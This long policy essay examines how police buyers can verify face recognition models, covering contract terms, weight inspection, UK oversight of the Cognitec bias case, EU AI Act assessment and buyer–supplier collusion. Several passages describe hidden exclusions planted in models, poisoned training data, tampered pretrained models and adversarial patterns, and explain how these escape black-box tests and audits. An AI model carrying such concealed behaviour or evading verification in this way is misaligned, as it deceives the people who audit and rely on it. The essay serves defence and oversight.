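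> Annex A lists every filter, setting, database rule and change to the model that exists to stop the system from reporting a person, object or event. The supplier will not add another without the buyer's written approval.

The annex can have a sealed part for protected witnesses and undercover officers that only an independent official reads. A supplier's own government might have secretly ordered it to hide certain faces. An honest supplier couldn't then sign the clause, and its refusal would alert the buyer. A dishonest supplier would sign anyway, but the buyer could show a clear breach of contract if the exclusion were discovered.

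The contract should let the buyer run seeded tests without warning, so that the supplier cannot prepare for them. It should also let the buyer keep the raw similarity scores and publish the results. The White House memorandum protects only an agency's right to share the supplier's test results internally. Without publication, a police force could buy a product that has just failed a test in the next county.

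**Access to the weights.** Black-box tests are unlikely to find an exclusion of one named person, so the buyer should be able to send an expert, bound by a confidentiality agreement, to inspect the weights and the output of the model's internal layers. The supplier should also deposit a copy of each version with a third party, so that if a suspicion arises two years later, the auditor can examine the version that was running at the time.

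**Notice and retesting of updates.** This term requires the supplier to send the buyer each new version and its fingerprint before installing it, and lets the buyer test it or stay with the old one. The notice should cover every change. The GSA clause requires notice only of changes for the worse, so the contractor judges which changes qualify, and a supplier that had just added a hidden exclusion would be unlikely to report it. The supplier could install urgent security fixes immediately, with a test soon afterwards.

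Poisoned data and tampered public models can enter a product without the supplier's knowledge. The supplier should therefore keep **provenance records** of where its training pictures came from, who labelled them, which public models it started from, and who could change the weights. It should keep these records for several years after the contract ends. NEC's assurance of "roughly equal" numbers of men and women would not be enough, because nobody could check it.

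**Liability for undisclosed exclusions.** Without a liability clause, a supplier caught secretly excluding someone from recognition might lose only the contract. The clause should cover any exclusion missing from the annex, whoever made it, because the buyer will rarely be able to prove intent. Ordinary failures need different treatment, since every model has some. If the system repeatedly fails to recognise one person whom other products recognise easily, the supplier should have to investigate and hand over the relevant records, and refusing to do so should count as a breach.

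The harm caused when a system fails to recognise a wanted man is hard to value, so the contract should fix in advance the sum the supplier would owe. Even a large sum may not deter a supplier from selling an exclusion. If the buyer has a 5% chance of discovering the exclusion and the supplier would then owe £1 million, the supplier's expected loss is only £50,000. A wealthy criminal could easily pay more than that to go unrecognised. Liability works better alongside tests that raise the chance of discovery, and it gives an honest supplier a reason to watch its own staff.

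### What suppliers object to

Suppliers' most common objection is that openness would give away trade secrets. The June 2026 draft of the GSA clause exempted trade secrets from its documentation requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The objection is fair for weights and training data, which are expensive to produce and easy to copy, but an inspector can examine them on the supplier's premises and take away only a report. The objection is much weaker for exclusions, because a rival would gain little from knowing that a product ignores staff in uniform.

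Disclosure can also create security risks. Someone who steals the weights can use them to design a pattern that fools the model, and criminals who read that the software misses people in a certain kind of hat can wear one to evade it. The buyer can deal with this by publishing overall miss rates immediately and withholding the details of a specific weakness until the supplier has fixed it. The contract should set a deadline for the fix, or the supplier could keep the weakness secret indefinitely.

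Cost is a problem for small suppliers and small buyers. For example, a field test that paid 200 volunteers £150 a day for three days would cost £90,000 before staff and equipment, which is a lot for one police force to pay for every update. Shared among the 43 forces in England and Wales, it would cost each about £2,100. One national test per version, plus a small test by each force of its own cameras and settings, makes more sense than 43 separate field tests.

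Suppliers may also argue that a published test soon stops being useful, because competitors will train their models to pass it. That is true if the pictures are published, but the National Physical Laboratory can publish its results without them. Even unpublished pictures lose value with use, and the laboratory has now used its 2022 collection to test products from NEC, Cognitec, Corsight and IDEMIA. IDEMIA also supplied the program that ran the searches. Nothing suggests that any of these companies trained on the pictures, but the laboratory should photograph some new volunteers for each round.

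A supplier can also refuse the terms. Even GSA, which buys on an enormous scale, made concessions to industry. Will reports that the final clause caps a contractor's liability for the cost of shutting down a system at 25% of the affected order, if the government ends the contract because of the contractor's failings. A town council negotiating alone would probably get weaker terms. Buyers get better terms when they negotiate together, and New Zealand's shared contract is a good model for this. If the lead agency negotiates a right to retest every update, every agency that joins can benefit. FEMA's experience suggests that such terms need to be in the shared contract from the start.

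### Why a ban on a supplier is different from an audit

Governments sometimes exclude suppliers because of where they come from. A US law passed in 2018 barred federal agencies from buying certain surveillance equipment made by the Chinese companies Hikvision and Dahua. The White House memorandum sets a milder preference, directing agencies to maximize their use of AI developed and produced in the United States.

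A hidden exclusion can escape every known test. Bans therefore have one clear advantage over audits, because they depend on who might be able to put pressure on a product's maker rather than on an examination of the product. A government with good reason to think that a hostile state controls a supplier shouldn't buy from it just because the product passed an audit.

But a ban doesn't show whether the remaining products work. Suppose a force has to replace a foreign model that misses 5% of wanted people with a domestic one that misses 15%. For every 1,000 wanted people who walk past the cameras, the domestic model will miss 100 more. Those extra misses could easily do more harm than an exclusion that hides a handful of spies, depending on who the spies are.

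A ban also does not stop an employee of a domestic company from taking a bribe, or a domestic intelligence service from hiding its own agents. Origin is hard to determine. GSA's first draft defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States", but an American company might train its model on pictures labelled abroad or start from a foreign public model.

*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that technology companies complained a later draft might shut out open-source AI. The final clause relaxes the rules on foreign control for models whose developers publish the weights, code and training data, but not if they publish only the weights. This distinction is sensible because outsiders can check much more when they have the data and code. Recognition models would benefit from the same approach. A buyer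 could accept a supplier from a country it partly trusts if the supplier agreed to deeper inspection, and ban only suppliers whose governments could force them to deceive the inspectors.

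## Who is able to verify a supplier's model?

A contract may let the buyer inspect a model, test every update and publish the results, but someone has to do that work. The table compares the current candidates in Britain. The row for certifiers is based on EU law, because British police don't yet have to buy certified software.

| Verifier | What it may see | Whom it answers to | Must it publish? |
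|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Everything | Owners and customers | No |
| Buyer | What the contract allows, plus its own watchlist, settings and video | Ministers or elected police commissioners | Mostly no, though people can request documents |
| National laboratory | Usually a working copy of the software | The client who pays for the test | The client decides |
| Data protection regulator | Records and equipment used to handle personal data | Parliament and the courts | Usually publishes audit summaries |
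| Police inspectorate | Police records, staff and premises | Independent, but the Home Secretary can order inspections | Yes, except passages that would harm national security or endanger someone |
| Court | Whatever it orders the parties to disclose | Higher courts | Usually |
| Certifier | Documents, training data and sometimes the model | The authority that licenses it | Rarely more than the certificate |
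| Academics | Public documents and whatever a police force agrees to show them | Universities and funders | No, but they normally want to |
| Journalists | Leaked or released documents | Editors | No, but they normally want to |

In general, the parties with the most access to a model publish the least about it. The supplier could find a hidden exclusion more easily than anyone else. Its checks are useful against a dishonest employee, but they are worthless if the company itself is responsible for the exclusion.

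The National Physical Laboratory has the skill to test a model, but it tests for what its client asks about. The Home Office asked about accuracy and differences between groups, so the laboratory wasn't looking for exclusions.

The ICO, the data protection regulator, had audited five police forces by August 2026. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO made 107 recommendations and the forces accepted all of them at least in part. The ICO wants forces to get their images from appropriate sources, delete them on time and check that their systems are accurate. This kind of audit is unlikely to reveal that the software ignores one particular man, though it can reveal that a force never tested the software.

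The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, specialises in how police behave. It grades all 43 forces in England and Wales and also inspects single topics in depth, as Cambridgeshire PCC's *HMICFRS Activity Report* (2026) explains.

The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner has limited power to check face recognition in England and Wales. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition* points out that the biometrics commissioner's legal functions there don't include oversight of police images, although the Scottish commissioner's do. The biometrics role in England and Wales was also vacant for almost a year until November 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

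Courts can force people to produce documents, but only after someone sues. A false match can prompt a lawsuit, but a wanted man whom the cameras miss won't sue over the error. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, is suing the Metropolitan Police because officers detained him for 30 minutes after a false match.

Academics can learn a lot from public documents. *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022), by MCTD, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, used meeting notes to show that the ethics body overseeing South Wales Police's trials apparently had no independent experts in human rights or data protection. To count a model's misses, academics need a police force to cooperate, as Essex Police did.

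Some researchers want Britain to add certifiers. The TrojAI report called for a certification body. PROBabLE Futures' *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* (2026), a response from a group of academics, proposes that police use only certified technology for high-risk purposes and get an independent regulator's permission first.

### Who knew about the Police National Database?

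In one case, a laboratory found that the Police National Database's Cognitec software wrongly matched women and Black and Asian people more often than white men. The laboratory measured the fault well, but the results took about 20 months to reach the regulator.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Home Office tests find more false positives for women than men, and differences between racial groups |
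| March 2024 | The laboratory gives the Home Office draft findings of possible bias |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias |
| October 2024 | Home Office ministers learn of it |
| April 2025 | The Home Office receives the final report |
| Late November 2025 | The ICO learns of the bias |
| Early December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the report |

Most of these dates come from a parliamentary answer by the policing minister, Jones (2026), in *Police*. Wilding and Boffey, who obtained internal police documents, reported the 2022 tests and the briefing of police chiefs in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

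In an earlier answer, the minister said the Home Office, as provider of the system, had commissioned the test so that forces could check that they were meeting their equality duty (Jones, 2025, in *Police*). After the Bridges judgment, forces couldn't delegate that duty. Yet police chiefs heard about the bias six months after the Home Office did. Some delay was reasonable, because the findings were only a draft and officials were discussing them with the laboratory and policing experts. Keeping the findings from the ICO for more than a year after that is much harder to justify.

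In the month the draft arrived, the Home Office (2024) assured the campaign group Privacy International that a comprehensive legal framework governed police face recognition and that the ICO regulated it. In August 2025, the ICO (2025) published a summary of its first police audit, which covered two forces that use live cameras and also search old footage. By then, the Home Office had held the final report for about four months. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

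In April 2025, the month the Home Office received the final report, the inspectorate told police forces to "fully exploit" searches of old footage and to run one before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Police ran more than 250,000 searches in 2024. At that rate, they would have run over 400,000 between the draft findings and the day the ICO heard about them.

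### The threshold that went up and came down

The National Police Chiefs' Council heard about the bias in September 2024 and greatly reduced it by ordering a higher match threshold. But the change also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

Of about 25,000 searches a month, the stricter setting would have cut the number that returned a potential match from 14,000 to 3,500. Many of the other 10,500 searches may have returned only innocent people, though forces saw the reduction as a loss. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 removed over 90% of false positives and added few misses. But that test used sharp photographs, and with blurred CCTV stills the higher threshold probably removed many correct matches too.

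To find out whether the lower threshold was worth the extra false matches, the council could have taken 1,000 solved cases in which other evidence identified the offender, searched again at both thresholds, and counted how often the offender appeared. A fall in the total number of matches can't settle that question.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold they were using. A UK parliamentary committee also asked the Home Office what threshold applied and how it kept track of people arrested after a wrong identification.

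Elected police commissioners complained that nobody had told the affected communities or the main organisations involved. Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, said the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design". By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knew how many people police had questioned because of a false match.

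The same department bought the software, paid for the test, decided when to publish the results and asked for an inspection. It would have helped to require the laboratory to send its findings to the ICO and the inspectorate on the day it sent them to the client, and to publish them within a few months. William Webster, the new Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, similarly asked for regulators to receive "prompt and relevant research data".

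### What the inspectors found in November 2026

Ministers asked the inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone, and the inspectorate published its report on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s account, says that some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, and that some acted on matches without enough other evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on results and took inappropriate action.

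This weakens the government's main defence. Jones had told Parliament that a trained user and an investigating officer must look at every potential match, and that these safeguards had always been in place. The safeguards protect people only if the officers know that the software can be wrong. The cases of inappropriate action show that matches did mislead officers, but a false match can happen to anyone, so these cases don't show how much of the harm came from bias.

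The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found two practices that make errors more likely. Officers searched with pictures that were blurred or contained several faces, and forces kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

Police ran 291,341 searches of old footage in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face comparison software. That is well above 56%, so police are probably not using the strict threshold, although the two figures may cover different kinds of search. CaraComp also reports that police don't always log their searches. Without a log, nobody can later work out why someone became a suspect, or whether searches for a particular man always returned no match.

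The inspection was valuable because it covered how officers use the results, which the laboratory couldn't see. But inspectors who interview officers and read case files will notice wrong matches much more easily than matches the system missed.

### Britain's planned watchdog

A week before that report, the Home Office announced an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The watchdog will advise on standards and, in extreme cases, could seek an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The law will also require independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. The Home Office had expected the replacement for Cognitec's software to be in operation in 2026, but it will be available to forces from 2027.

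According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the watchdog will take over and expand existing oversight roles. That should help, because in the Cognitec case each body could reasonably think another was responsible. It could also create a new overlap, since the ICO insists in *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) that data protection law remain central.

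Webster welcomed the plan but asked who would judge whether a technology works, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and specialists. He also asked for more detail on its audit powers in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, 2026). His questions matter because a watchdog that can only read documents would repeat the ICO's experience, and one that can seize a copy of the installed model would learn little more without staff who can examine it.

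### When EU law requires an outside assessment

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes further on paper. It classes software that identifies people at a distance as high-risk, but not software that only confirms that a traveller matches a passport. A supplier must show that a high-risk system meets requirements on data, accuracy, human oversight and security before selling it.

A supplier of a biometric system may do its own assessment if it fully applies standards recognised by the EU. If no such standards exist, or the supplier applies only some of them, it must use an outside assessor, known as a notified body. Suppliers can normally choose their assessor, but for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the assessor is a public body called the market surveillance authority. Each country must give this role to its data protection authority or to another body that meets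 the same conditions of independence.

This prevents a supplier from shopping around for a lenient assessor. It also gives a difficult engineering task to organisations that mostly employ lawyers. Once the standards are ready, a supplier that follows them can avoid the outside assessment, even for a police system.

The assessor starts with the supplier's documents and quality controls. It can have full access to the training and testing data if its task requires it. It can demand more tests, and must run its own if the supplier's are unsatisfactory. It gets access to the trained model and its weights only after it has tried every other reasonable way to check the system, found them insufficient and given reasons.

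That order protects trade secrets, but it is better for finding ordinary failures than hidden exclusions. A model that ignores one man will probably pass every earlier check, so the assessor will have no specific reason to ask for the weights. The assessor could argue that documents and black-box tests can never rule out a hidden exclusion, but it is unclear whether such a general argument would count as a sufficient reason.

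The Act requires suppliers to guard, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and tampered pretrained models. This requirement treats the supplier as the victim of an attack, but the supplier writes most of the documents that the assessor reads.

A certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. Suppliers register police systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see. Software that detects weapons or abandoned bags isn't biometric, so the supplier does its own assessment even when the software counts as high-risk under the same list. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for defence or national security.

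These rules were due to apply to biometric systems from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Cognitec is German and IDEMIA is French, so British police could eventually ask both companies for the documents they prepare for EU assessors.

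### How US defence agencies check vision models

US defence and intelligence agencies have the clearances and classified images that outside assessors lack. In June 2024, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images, announced a pilot scheme to accredit AI models for that work. The scheme, AGAIM, was meant to evaluate models within a standard framework so that one office could rely on a model another had examined.

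The agency also runs much of Maven, the Pentagon's target-finding programme, so it buys and uses models as well as examining them. It has a strong reason to find ordinary failures, since a missed missile launcher could get soldiers killed, but less reason to tell others about them. Accreditation should reassure other buyers only if they can see what the agency tested and which version passed.

The Defense Department has been more open with its test software. Its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) has produced free tools for testing vision models. One tool, MAITE, gives models and datasets a common format, so a tester can run the same test on several suppliers' products. DataEval checks a dataset for problems such as duplicates and unusual pictures. NRTK alters pictures to imitate blur and other effects of cameras and weather, and HEART tests whether adversarial patterns can fool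 the model.

A university or a town council could use the same tools on an object detector if the supplier let it run enough pictures through the model. The tools are designed mainly for models that label pictures or draw boxes around objects, so a tester would have to adapt them for face recognition. They make ordinary failures easier to find, but are little help in finding an exclusion of one person.

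### When the buyer wants the exclusion

Contracts work because the buyer and the supplier have different interests. Suppose instead that a police chief asks a supplier to make the cameras ignore his business partner, and the supplier agrees in order to keep the contract. Both sign an annex that lists no exclusions. The installed model's fingerprint matches that of the model the force approved. The force chooses the volunteers for every field test and never includes the partner.

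A verifier can catch deliberate exclusions only if it can inspect the system without the buyer's invitation and choose its own test cases. An inspector could get the list of wanted people from the courts, compare it with the watchlist, and search for each person using a second photograph from another agency's records. These checks would reveal a deleted entry or a face that the model doesn't match, but not the exclusion of someone no court has named yet, such as a politician's friend whom detectives have quietly decided not to investigate.

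Requiring more people to approve each change also makes collusion riskier. Suppose everyone who knows about the exclusion has an independent 5% chance of exposing it each year. The chance that it stays secret for five years is then

0.95^(5 × number of people who know)

This is about 60% with two people and about 8% with ten. The 5% is invented, and conspirators don't behave independently, but the comparison shows why a buyer shouldn't let one manager and one engineer change a model on their own. Involving more people helps only if they understand what they are approving and can report it to someone outside the force.

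The Police National Database was a much milder case. Nobody has suggested that Cognitec or the police wanted to exclude anyone. But the police preferred a setting they knew to be less fair, the Home Office kept the findings private, and the people most likely to suffer from false matches didn't know there was anything to object to.

Collusion is hardest to detect when the buyer is the national government, because it may also fund the laboratory and appoint the inspectors. The verifier then needs a budget and a term of office that the department using the software can't reduce, and the right to report directly to Parliament.

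### When the verifier lacks clearance

The opposite problem arises when an honest inspector finds a lawful exclusion that she isn't allowed to know about. Suppose the software fails to recognise a woman in any of five good photographs, while another company's product recognises her in all five. The woman may be an undercover officer whose record the government has shielded. If the inspector publishes the finding, asks the supplier about it or even writes the woman's name in an ordinary report, she could put the officer in danger.

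Verification could be limited to people with security clearance, as the EU's AI Act requires in one situation. When a police or immigration authority develops its own high-risk biometric system, the technical documents stay on its premises, and only cleared staff from the market surveillance authority may read them. British inspectors can leave passages out of a published report if publishing them would be dangerous. However, the proposed British framework may not cover covert uses. The government describes it as covering "overt surveillance technologies", and Computer Weekly reports that the consultation left out some technology because the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 already governs it. PROBabLE Futures wanted the new law to cover covert uses as well.

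Inspectors who can't get clearance need a cleared official to whom they can pass suspicious cases. But if an inspector sends one name and the official replies that the exclusion is authorised, the inspector learns that this person is protected. Inspectors should instead send all their unexplained failures together, perhaps 40 people, most of whom the software misses for ordinary reasons. The official checks the names against the sealed register of exclusions, investigates those not listed, and reports only whether any of the 40 were excluded without authorisation.

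Retesting after repairs can also reveal to the inspector who is protected. If the supplier fixes 37 of the 40 failures and the inspector retests the same people, the three who still fail are probably the protected ones. The cleared official should therefore carry out the second test.

The inspector also needs assurance that the official isn't covering up for a colleague by adding an approval after she has found the exclusion. Before the test begins, the keeper of the register could add a long random number to the file and give her the file's cryptographic fingerprint. The random number prevents anyone from using the fingerprint to check guesses about who is on the register. A judge with clearance could later confirm that the fingerprint still matches and that each entry had a lawful basis. Adding a name in the meantime would change the fingerprint, so the judge could detect a late approval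 without the inspector ever seeing the names.
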